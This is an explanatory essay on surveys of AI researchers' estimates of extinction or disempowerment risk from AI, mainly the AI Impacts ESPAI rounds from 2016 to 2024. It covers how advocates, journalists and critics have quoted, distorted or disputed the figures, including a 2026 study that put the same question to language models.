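# Surveys of AI researchers' extinction-risk estimates as evidence in public argument

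## The surveys and their results

People often claim in public debate that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. The claim comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a series of online surveys that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each time, the group asked people who had recently published at leading AI venues when machines would outperform humans and how good or bad the consequences would be. Katja Grace leads the group, and TIME's profile *Katja Grace* describes her as its co-founder and lead researcher.

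The newest version of the claim rests on the answers of 1,489 people, who in December 2024 each answered one of three questions about the chance that AI leads to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Of these, 51%, about 760 people, gave a figure of 10% or more. These numbers come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The popular wording of the claim leaves out disempowerment. AI Impacts asked about extinction and a lasting loss of human power together, so a respondent who expected humanity to survive under the permanent control of machines could also have given a high number.

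Reports on the survey summarize hundreds or thousands of answers as a median or a mean. The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked, and the mean is the ordinary average. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 15.6%, and the 60% answer accounts for most of the gap. The ESPAI answers are similar, with many low figures, a few very high ones, and a mean roughly two to three times the median. If the median is 10%, at least half of the respondents gave 10% or more, so "the median researcher says 10%" and "half of researchers say at least 10%" express nearly the same finding.

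The response rate is the share of people successfully contacted who answered at least one question. In the ESPAI it has fallen with every round, from about a fifth in 2016 to a tenth in 2024. Critics and defenders of the survey disagree about how much this matters.

### How AI Impacts finds its respondents

AI Impacts finds people to survey through the author lists of published papers. In 2016 and 2022 it used papers from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). In 2022 it invited a random half of the people who had published there the year before. In 2023 it added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the Journal of Machine Learning Research, and it used all six venues again in 2024.

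One paper in the preceding year is enough to qualify, so such a list includes doctoral students with a single co-authored paper as well as heads of large laboratories. It misses people who work on AI but don't publish at these venues. According to Portfolio, the team that ran the survey thinks it probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less at the six venues than they used to.

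The wider list could have made the 2023 answers hard to compare with those of 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the 2023 round, reports that respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample where the two were compared.

The 2023 round also has the fullest public record of how the invitations went out. The team collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a summary on the group's wiki, describes a pilot study that preceded the main survey. AI Impacts put the addresses in random order, offered payment to the first 1,003 people and offered none to the next 1,003. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts decided to pay everyone $50, including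 the unpaid pilot group.

The remaining 18,060 people received their invitations on 15 October 2023. Reminders followed on the 17th, 20th, 22nd and 23rd, and the survey closed on the 24th, so most of the sample had nine days to respond. Grace and colleagues deliberately kept the emails' description of the survey vague, to make people less likely to decide whether to take part based on their views about the subject. They also registered the survey and its analysis in advance, which limited their freedom to choose a method after seeing the answers.

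Of the 20,066 addresses, 1,607 bounced or failed. That left 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people answered, a response rate of 15%. This count includes anyone who answered at least one question, but that makes little difference because the survey software recorded 95% of the responses as finished.

For the 2024 round, Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 answers, or 10%. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, nearly a quarter of those who answered, and analysed the other 1,580. It would be wrong to give 8% (1,580 out of 19,874) as the response rate, because the 19,874 still includes the mistaken invitations. If the same proportion of the people who never replied were also invited by mistake, the rate among properly invited researchers would still be about 10%.

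### Random assignment

The full questionnaire is too long for one person, so AI Impacts gives each respondent a randomly chosen part of it. In 2023, for instance, the survey covered 39 specific tasks, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. Each respondent estimated when AI would be able to do four of them, and each task received about 250 estimates.

AI Impacts also uses random assignment to test the effect of wording. In the 2023 survey, half of the respondents estimated the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half were given fixed dates and estimated the probability for each. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should hold the same opinions on average, so a large difference between their answers suggests that the wording affected them.

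In the 2023 survey, nearly all participants (2,704 people) answered a broad question about the long-run effects of advanced AI. Each participant was also randomly assigned only one of three more direct questions about extinction. Of those who answered, 1,321 people had the general variant, 661 had a variant about losing control of AI, and 655 had a variant with a time limit of 100 years.

This design makes the sample for each question smaller than the total number of respondents. The 2022 round had 738 respondents, but only 149 answered the general variant and 162 the variant about control. The 10% median that supports an earlier version of the "half of AI researchers" claim comes from those 162 people.

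### The questions about extinction

The oldest question on the subject, from 2016, is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asks respondents to ignore tasks in which being human is inherently an advantage, such as serving on a jury. It also asks them to "think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI exists once such machines could be built, even if no one uses them.

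The question tells respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and asks how "positive or negative" they expect its effect on humanity to be "in the long run". They answer by dividing 100% among five outcomes:

- "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as the example
- "on balance good"
- roughly neutral
- "on balance bad"
- "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example

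We can call the share that a respondent gives to the last of these their answer to the extremely-bad-outcome question. Extinction is an example in the question, so a respondent might also count other disasters of similar severity.

The extinction-or-disempowerment question is more direct, and it does not ask respondents to assume that HLMI will arrive. All three variants begin with the words "What probability do you put on" and all three name the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause and the period:

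- The general variant names "future AI advances" as the cause and sets no time limit.
- The control variant names "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", again with no time limit.
- The 100-year variant repeats the general one and adds "within the next 100 years".

AI Impacts used the general and control variants in 2022 and added the 100-year variant in 2023. Grace and colleagues say they wanted to learn which scenarios worried respondents and how much the wording changed the answers.

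### Results by round

The table compares the four rounds. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' announcement of the 2024 results, is followed by a list of the earlier rounds that gives 352 respondents for 2016 and 738 for 2022. For the number of people invited in those two rounds, the table uses the commonly cited figures of 1,634 and about 4,271. The lower rows give the median first, then the mean.

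| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | 2016 | mid-2022 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| Venues | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Invited | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 20,066 (18,459 reached) | 19,874 |
| Answered | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) |
| Response rate | 21.5% | 17.3% | 15.0% | 10.3% |
| Extremely bad outcome | 5%; mean not given | 5%; 14% | 5%; 9% | not given |
| General variant | no figure | 5%; 15.7% | 5%; 16.2% | 10%; 18.3% |
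| Control variant | no figure | 10%; 20.5% | 10%; 19.4% | not given |
| 100-year variant | no figure | not asked | 5%; 14.4% | not given |

For 2024, Portfolio gives separate results only for the general variant, along with a combined result for all three.

The median for an extremely bad outcome, the best-known number in the series, was 5% in each of the first three rounds. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 round, lists medians of 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for good, 20% for neutral and 10% for bad. By 2023 the median for an extremely good outcome had halved to 10%, and the median for a bad outcome had risen to 15%. The five medians need not add up to 100%, because each is the middle answer for a separate outcome. The 2023 means, which do add up to 100%, were 23% for extremely good, 29% for good, 21% for neutral, 18% for bad and 9% for extremely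 bad.

A single figure also doesn't show how mixed most individual answers are. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48.4% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 58.6% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Almost two thirds of all respondents gave some probability to both extremes. Most people who contribute to the extinction figure therefore expect AI to turn out well or tolerably, but are unwilling to rule out the worst outcome.

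The direct questions gave similar medians and higher means. On the general variant, the mean was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, and the median was 5% both times. These results are close, given that only 149 people answered this variant in 2022. But opinion varied widely, with the middle half of the 2023 answers spanning 19 percentage points, nearly four times the median. The control variant produced the highest figures in both years, even though loss of control is only one way AI might cause extinction. This is one of several signs that wording affects the answers.

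The share of respondents who gave at least 10% also depended on the question. In 2023 it was 38% for the extremely-bad-outcome question and between 41.2% and 51.4% for the three direct variants. The 51.4% must be from the control variant, because only that variant had a median of 10%. The claim that "half of AI researchers" gave at least 10% was therefore accurate for one of the four questions.

One sentence in the preprint by Grace and colleagues describes these shares as the respondents who estimated a "greater than 10%" chance, while its abstract and chart use 10% or higher. The second wording is correct. When the median is exactly 10%, at most half of the answers can be above 10%, so the 51.4% must include people who answered 10%. The journal version, whose first three authors are Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, uses "at least a 10% chance" and rounds the range across all four questions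 to between 38% and 51%.

In 2024 the median on the general variant doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three variants, Portfolio reports a mean of 18.2%, with 51% of respondents at 10% or more and 26% at 25% or more. Weighting the three 2023 means by the number of people who answered each variant gives about 16.6%, so the combined mean rose by less than two percentage points. Concern increased somewhat between the two rounds, but a reader who sees only that the median doubled will overestimate the increase.

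Expectations about timing changed more. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's three points, averages the curves, and uses the year in which the average curve reaches 50% as the headline date. For HLMI, that date was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date as 2059, but revised it after changing its code and data cleaning. The extinction figures are medians and means of the percentages respondents entered, with no curve-fitting.

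These dates also depend on the question. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 about machines taking over every occupation, instead of every task, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than for HLMI. A similar gap has appeared in every round, and Grace and colleagues wrote that they did not know what accounts for it in the 2023 results.

Only a small part of the questionnaire is about extinction, and more respondents worry about other dangers. In 2024, 83% thought that AI-generated false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that 46% thought the same about a powerful AI with wrongly set goals. About 72% wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, compared with 70% in 2023. Respondents disagreed about whether AI should advance faster or slower.

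### Publication

The paper on the 2016 round appeared as a preprint in 2017 and in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2018. Grace writes in *FAQ*, a post about the survey's methodology, that it was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. The same journal later published the paper on the 2023 round. For the 2022 round, AI Impacts lists web summaries but no paper. Grace has since called the blog post on that round "terse" and suggested that thin descriptions of the method helped misunderstandings spread.

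The 2023 results came out as a preprint in January 2024, about ten weeks after the survey closed. The 2024 results took far longer. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked in a forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, about newer surveys with similar findings, and Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". Her methodology post, dated 31 October 2025 in the AI Impacts blog index, still listed them as "coming soon". Portfolio and a Czech report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, both date their publication to September 2026, some 21 months after fieldwork. The Czech report gives the same median of 10% and rounds the mean to 18%. Neither article explains the delay.

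AI Impacts describes the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers "conducted at the time", but its own list shows 2,778 respondents for 2023, so the earlier round was larger on any count. News reports in the autumn of 2026 presented the 2024 results as new, but the respondents answered in December 2024, and the survey cannot show whether the AI developments of 2025 and 2026 have changed their minds.

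## How advocates, journalists and critics have used the figures

### The 2016 exchange

People were already arguing over polls of AI researchers before AI Impacts published its first ESPAI results. In September 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *MIT Technology Review* against the fears the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had raised in *Superintelligence*. Etzioni complained that Bostrom's main source on when human-level AI would arrive was a set of opinion surveys, and then offered a survey of his own.

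AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that in March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a single question on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows. The AAAI honours fellows for contributions that usually span at least ten years. The question repeated Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 chose "never".

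Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and 74 of the 80 answers fell into that category. His article's subtitle stated more bluntly that, among the people who should really know, "few believe AI is a threat to humanity".

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat to humanity. Russell had taken the survey and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the unworried. By that logic, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They added that Etzioni could just as easily have announced that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

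A poll also supported their view. Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

Dafoe and Russell were right that a question about dates cannot show whether people are afraid, since someone can expect superintelligence in forty years and still dread it. But their own figure is less precise than it looks, because it combines the probabilities of a bad outcome and a catastrophic one. A respondent who gave 14% to a mildly bad result and 1% to catastrophe would count toward their worried majority. In the 2023 ESPAI, which used a similar scale, respondents on average gave twice as much probability to "on balance bad" as to "extremely bad".

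Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he stood by the survey and said that scientists should assess claims about AI risk "based on data". Dafoe and Russell had insisted that Bostrom's argument did not depend on any forecast of when superintelligence would arrive, but they had still cited another survey in response to Etzioni's. Both sides have continued to answer surveys with other surveys.

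### "Half of AI researchers"

In 2016 the sceptic referred to a survey in his headline. By the spring of 2023, most of the people citing a survey were calling for restraint, and the one they cited was the 2022 ESPAI.

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, which is best known for criticising social media, presented a talk, "The AI Dilemma", to heads of institutions and media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, the speaker introduces the extinction figure as "a stat that took me by surprise" and then repeats it. A second transcript, Center for Humane Technology's *The Ai Dilemma*, begins with an imagined telephone call from Robert Oppenheimer in 1944 and gives the same figure immediately afterwards. The Center also listed the figure first among the "major takeaways" on its page for the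 talk.

Harris and Raskin brought the claim to a wider public in a television interview with the newsreader Lester Holt, a transcript of which is included in *Video Link*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. On 24 March 2023, they and the historian Yuval Noah Harari called for AI companies to slow down until society could absorb their products safely, in the New York Times essay *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). A month later, the physicist Max Tegmark used the figure twice in a TIME essay, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023).

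The table shows each version's wording next to the survey result that best fits the claim, the 10% median on the control variant.

| Version | Who | What they did | Outcome | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 survey, control variant | at least half of 162 respondents | gave a probability of 10% or more | "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" |
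| Center for Humane Technology, talk | "50% of AI researchers" | "believe there's a 10% or greater chance" | "humans go extinct" | "our inability to control AI" |
| *Video Link*, interview | "nearly half" of those in a survey of AI researchers | "said they believe there's at least a 10% chance" | "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction" | AI |
| Harari and colleagues | "Half of those surveyed" | "stated that there was a 10 percent or greater chance" | "human extinction (or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment)" | "future A.I. systems" |
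| Tegmark | "half of AI researchers" | "give AI at least 10% chance" | "human extinction" | AI |

The talk and Tegmark's essay present the respondents' answers as the views of researchers in general. This is justified only if the people who didn't respond think much like those who did. Harari and colleagues referred to "those surveyed", but described them as more than 700 "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". Anyone with a paper at one of two conferences qualified for the survey, and the figure came from only 162 people. Some critics understated the response rate as 4% by dividing the number of people who answered one variant of the question by the number invited to take the survey.

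Public accounts also dropped disempowerment from the survey's combined result. AI Impacts cannot tell how much of each answer refers to literal extinction, and Grace lists this among the survey's main limitations. Some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind, and she concedes that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead. Nobody can consistently give extinction alone a higher probability than "extinction or disempowerment", so the share of respondents who would have given extinction alone 10% or more is at most the share who gave the combined outcome that probability, and it might be much smaller.

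The change from "giving" a probability to "believing" it is subtler. Saying that someone "believes" there is a 10% chance of extinction suggests that they have weighed the matter and reached a view. Tegmark's verb, "give", is more accurate, because the survey asked for a number, and a researcher who had never considered the question could supply one in a few seconds.

Naming a failure of control as the cause matters because only the control variant had a median of 10%. The general variant's median was 5%, so fewer than half of the people who answered it can have given 10% or more. Tegmark, and Harari and colleagues, left out the failure of control, so their sentences describe the general question, for which "half" was false. The talk included the cause but omitted disempowerment. Holt's version resembles the older question about an extremely bad outcome, and his "nearly half" is at least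 compatible with that question's 5% median.

Many respondents gave high figures, so the result was already alarming without these changes. But the errors tend to make it sound more alarming, and later writers copied them along with the number. Stuff (2023), a South African technology site, repeated the New York Times figure on 17 April, and Futurism quoted Tegmark's sentence.

### The aeroplane comparison

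Harari and colleagues open their essay by asking whether readers would still board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it said there was a 10% chance that it would crash and kill everyone on board. Harris and Raskin also used the comparison in the talk and the television interview. It has probably done more to make the survey famous than any table of results.

The airplane analogy is right about how to treat a small chance of a grave loss. Passengers don't wait for the engineers to agree that a crash is likely before getting off. The argument also survives most corrections to the figures. If half the engineers put the chance of a crash at 10% or more and the other half saw no danger, the average estimate would still be at least 5%, and a sensible passenger would refuse to board at 1%. Pointing out that the general variant of the survey question had a median of 5%, not 10%, corrects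 the quotation but does little to weaken the argument for caution.

The comparison is misleading because an engineer's 10% would rest on far more evidence than a survey respondent's. The engineers have a finished design, test results and records of earlier crashes, and one who put the danger at 10% could presumably point to the part that might fail. The respondents were guessing about machines that nobody had built. AI Impacts did not ask them to identify a specific fault, and many had not helped build the systems the essay discussed.

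The passenger also has an easier choice, because staying on the ground means missing a trip, while holding back AI could mean going without medical treatments or safer roads. Etzioni had complained in 2016 that "doom-and-gloom predictions" overlook such benefits. Dafoe and Russell replied that nuclear engineers who study meltdowns are not forgetting about cheap electricity. Their reply is a good defence of studying the danger, but it doesn't settle how much benefit to give up to avoid it.

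A defender of the comparison can argue that the lack of crash data is itself a reason for caution. No regulator would let a new aircraft carry passengers if the engineers could not say whether it had a 1% or a 20% chance of crashing. Harari and colleagues make a similar point when they note that drug companies must pass safety checks before they can sell a medicine. This argument is stronger than the one about the 10%, and it hardly relies on the survey. Its premise is that developers should have to show that an AI system is safe before they release it, and a person could accept or reject that premise whatever the median researcher thinks.

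Tegmark used the analogy of an asteroid instead. If half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing extinction, he wrote, people would expect humanity to rush to deflect it. But astronomers can measure an orbit, calculate the chance of impact and revise it as new observations come in. If half of them said 10%, the other half would probably give a similar figure because they would be using the same data. AI researchers have no such shared calculation. Tegmark does address the objection about benefits. He accepts that superintelligence could bring enormous gains, but only if people first learn how to align it with human goals.

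### Coverage of the 2023 round

AI Impacts released its next survey in January 2024, and this time its own summary was fairly careful. A post of 4 January, which DailyAI reproduced, gave a "median 5% or more" for "human extinction or similar" and said that between a third and a half of respondents gave "over 10%" across four questions. The words "or similar" allowed for disempowerment as well as extinction. But "over 10%" should have been "at least 10%", an error the post shared with the preprint, and IFLScience repeated the preprint's version.

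Grace told New Scientist it was "an important signal" that most AI researchers don't find the destruction of humanity strongly implausible, and "much more telling than the exact percentage risk". The Washington Examiner reprinted her remarks in *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024). Her claim is modest, and the data support it better than they support any single number. It also contradicts the impression Etzioni's subtitle gave in 2016.

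Headline writers preferred to quote the percentage. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median of widely varying guesses as a risk researchers agreed on. Its opening sentence also tied the 5% to AI becoming "uncontrollable", although the median for loss of control was 10%. The Washington Examiner's "5% or greater" was more accurate, since at least half of respondents gave 5% or more. But the article wrongly reported that AI had an even chance of beating humans at all 39 of the survey's sample tasks by 2047. The survey gave that date for high-level machine intelligence, a far more demanding standard.

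Other mistakes made the results look milder. The technology site Decrypt reported the median estimate of 5% as the view of 5% of researchers, which implied that the other 95% had dismissed the danger. IFLScience called the 5% a "mean", when the mean on the general variant was 16.2%. Gizmodo reported that about half of the optimists gave extinction a "non-zero" chance, but about half of them gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more, so the share above zero must have been at least that large. The errors don't all favour one side, and most come from reporters having to fit an unfamiliar statistic into one sentence.

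Some outlets led with findings other than extinction risk. VentureBeat began with the forecast that machines might outperform humans at every task much sooner than respondents had thought a year earlier. This was arguably the bigger news, because the forecast dates had shifted by more than a decade while the median extinction estimates had not changed.

The most critical account was Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which quoted researchers who objected to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. He said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and complained that some made respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence would arrive. The question about an extremely bad outcome does require that assumption, but the three direct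 questions about extinction do not. He also doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and wanted funding for research that would properly assess each risk and benefit.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He said it never specified a mechanism for extinction, and that such "vague, hyped-up notions" distract people from urgent existing problems. Grace answered that the subject deserves "at least one survey", not that it should crowd out everything else.

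The two parts of Van Erven's complaint are not equally strong. The lack of a mechanism is a real weakness if someone wants to treat the answers as a risk assessment. The charge of distraction is about public attention, and critics of extinction talk could also draw headlines from the survey, such as its finding that more than 80% of respondents expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI-generated misinformation.

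### The funding objection

Scientific American also reported that some researchers had suggested the effective altruism movement influenced how AI Impacts framed its questions. AI Impacts has received funds from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which both support the movement. Effective altruism tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and has come to regard AI as one of the main threats to human survival. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has studied the movement's campaigns on AI, said that more and more people were reconsidering whether it should set the agenda for the AI industry and its regulation.

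Grace told the magazine that if the criticism is simply "that we are EAs", "it's probably hard to head off". She pointed out she had written a long piece on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and described her colleagues' beliefs as "more all over the place than people think".

In her later post on methodology, Grace also argued that the team gains little by pleasing anyone, because funding for this kind of work has been easy to find. Much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents, because payment brings in people who would otherwise ignore the invitation. She thought it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias in who responds and then feel obliged to put the bias back for the funders' sake.

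This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks that AI Impacts rigged its sample. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about framing, because a group that worries about extinction may choose to ask about it, and phrase its questions accordingly, without any pressure from a funder. The ease of finding money can also support the critics, since such money is available partly because some funders share the worry.

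Readers can judge the framing without guessing at anyone's motives, because the questions are public and have stayed almost the same since 2016. The 2023 data are public too. The funding is a reason to read both closely. It would justify distrusting the results if a group with different funders asked comparable people a comparable question and got very different answers.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

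The 2024 results came out in September 2026, during a much more prominent public argument about AI risk. That month Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at the AI companies OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing both of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how to keep AI systems acting as people intend, publicly backed Coxon. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* quotes Hubinger's estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

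Hubinger's estimate and the 2024 median share a number but describe different risks. Hubinger was talking about the death of all humans within ten years, while AI Impacts asked about extinction or disempowerment with no time limit. Anyone who agrees with Hubinger must also give more than 10% on the general variant, because extinction within a decade would count as that outcome. But a respondent who has in mind a slow loss of human power two centuries from now could give 10% without agreeing with him.

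The two numbers also come from different sources. Hubinger works on the problem full time and spoke for himself, while the median summarises the answers of hundreds of people, many of whom work on something else. The survey shows that concern reaches well beyond a few insiders, but it can't confirm their forecast.

News coverage varied in how accurately it attributed the estimate. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* credited it to one researcher, and Financial Express said it was not Anthropic's official estimate. The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* attributed it to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", which shortened Hubinger's timeframe by about six years. The article itself got both points right.

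Axios listed Hubinger's number alongside three others: 10% to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, as much as 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction, so readers could easily mistake the four figures for estimates of the same thing. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton told the BBC a 10% chance within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", and also that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

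Axios used a new version of the aeroplane analogy, asking readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe, with no known way to make it safe. This version fits Hubinger's warning much better than the original analogy fitted the survey, because the speaker is responsible for the product and the danger lies in an unfinished design. Axios also noted that people inside a laboratory may use 10% as shorthand for "enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology", while people outside hear a safety alarm.

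Portfolio used the 2024 results to show that the fear was neither new nor confined to dissenters at the technology companies. It was more careful than most 2023 coverage, explaining that the question included disempowerment and that the answers were guesses, not measured frequencies. It also warned against reading the answers as a call to slow AI development. AI Impacts had asked what global pace of development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years. Faster and slower each drew 34%, and 29% chose the current pace. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% in 2023 to 9%.

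A month later, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on another survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The difference between the two results may reflect a real change of opinion after the events of 2026, but the earlier survey asked which pace made people optimistic, while the later one asked which policy they favoured. The surveys may also have reached different people.

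### Reuse of the survey question

By 2026 researchers were comparing other groups' answers with the ESPAI results. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a team asked the audience of an event at Harvard University an adapted version of the general variant. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band and the mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the AI researchers of 2023. The team didn't conclude that the public is ten times as worried. People who attend an event on AI risk chose to be there, the wording was slightly different, and the audience picked from bands while the researchers typed a number.

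The psychologist Julian Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, instead put the question to language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. In November 2026 he sent the general variant, word for word, to a large set of them and analysed answers from 241 models by 33 developers. Each model gave a probability, a range and a short explanation, and he repeated every query five times.

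The models' median answer was 10%, and their answers varied far less than people's do. The middle 90% ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers surveyed in 2023. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to about 13% for the most expensive. Newer models' answers were closer together but no higher. When Kauk asked for the most likely cause, 88% of the answers were loss of control.

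Kauk doubts that these are independent judgments. Language models are trained on large amounts of human writing, which probably includes this survey and the articles about it. Of the explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. He warns that AI systems may convey a consensus on the risk "that does not exist among humans".

The models' typical answer, 10%, matches neither the median nor the mean of the researchers who answered the identical question in 2023. It does match the figure in the "half of AI researchers" claim and the lower end of Hinton's range. This is weak evidence that the models learned more from the public argument than from the survey's tables. They may also give 10% simply because it is a round number. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist in models trained without the published figures. Until someone does, a person who cites the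 models as further support for the survey may be counting the same answers twice.

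## Response rates and who answered

Statements about "half of AI researchers" describe a whole profession using answers from the minority who chose to reply. In 2023, 85% of the people whom Grace and colleagues reached did not reply. If researchers who worry about AI are more willing than their colleagues to spend fifteen minutes on questions about its future, the published figures exaggerate how common the worry is. Survey researchers call this non-response bias, the error that occurs when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't.

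In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Müller (2025) reprint the invitation they sent for the poll that Dafoe and Russell later used to argue against Etzioni. The invitation warned that the answers would "only reflect the actual views of researchers if we get nearly everybody", and it asked people to reply even if they thought the exercise "futile or misguided". No ESPAI round has come close to getting replies from nearly everybody.

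In January 2024, a critic of the 2023 survey commented on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the results, that many AI researchers seem unworried, so they may have ignored the survey, and that they would have answered it differently. The critic also said that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%. AI Impacts got 15% while offering $50 per respondent, probably far more than other large surveys pay.

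### The 4% figure

The best-known criticism cited a much lower response rate. In 2023 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, the Swedish science journalist Maria Gunther and Mathias Sundin, who writes for the news site Warp News, criticised Tegmark's use of the "half of AI researchers" figure. Mitchell published a fact-check, and Sundin (2023), in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, called the claim a "factoid" and said the question behind it had a response rate of 4%.

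Sundin got a response rate of 4% by dividing the 162 people who answered the control variant by the 4,271 people AI Impacts had invited. Both counts are right, but the resulting rate is too low because AI Impacts put each variant to only a random part of the sample. About 22% of the 738 respondents answered this one, so if everyone invited had taken part, about 940 people would have answered it. The 162 answers are 17% of 940, the same rate as for the survey as a whole. AI Impacts counted some partly completed questionnaires among the 738, so the true rate for this question may be somewhat below 17%, though still far above 4%.

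If AI Impacts had asked all 738 respondents only the control question, Sundin's method would give a response rate of 17%, even though exactly the same people had taken part. Splitting respondents at random makes the sample for each question smaller but no less representative.

A smaller sample does bring more random error. Of the 162 respondents, 81 gave a probability of 10% or more. The 95% margin of error for that share is about 8 percentage points, so the result was compatible with anything from 42% to 58%, even if the respondents were perfectly typical. The 2023 round largely removed this worry by putting the control variant to four times as many people, which cut the margin to about 4 points. In that round, 51.4% gave at least 10%.

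Sundin had better objections than the 4% figure. He pointed out that campaigners had picked the variant with the higher median, and that the question about five outcomes, which 559 people answered in 2022, produced more optimistic results. On average, those respondents gave an extremely good outcome a 24% chance and an extremely bad one 14%. He joked that one could equally announce a "50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise", since 20% of respondents gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance. But Grace and colleagues report that 48% of the 2022 respondents to the same question gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The television interview's "nearly half" was therefore accurate, and the choice of variant explains little of the 2022 result.

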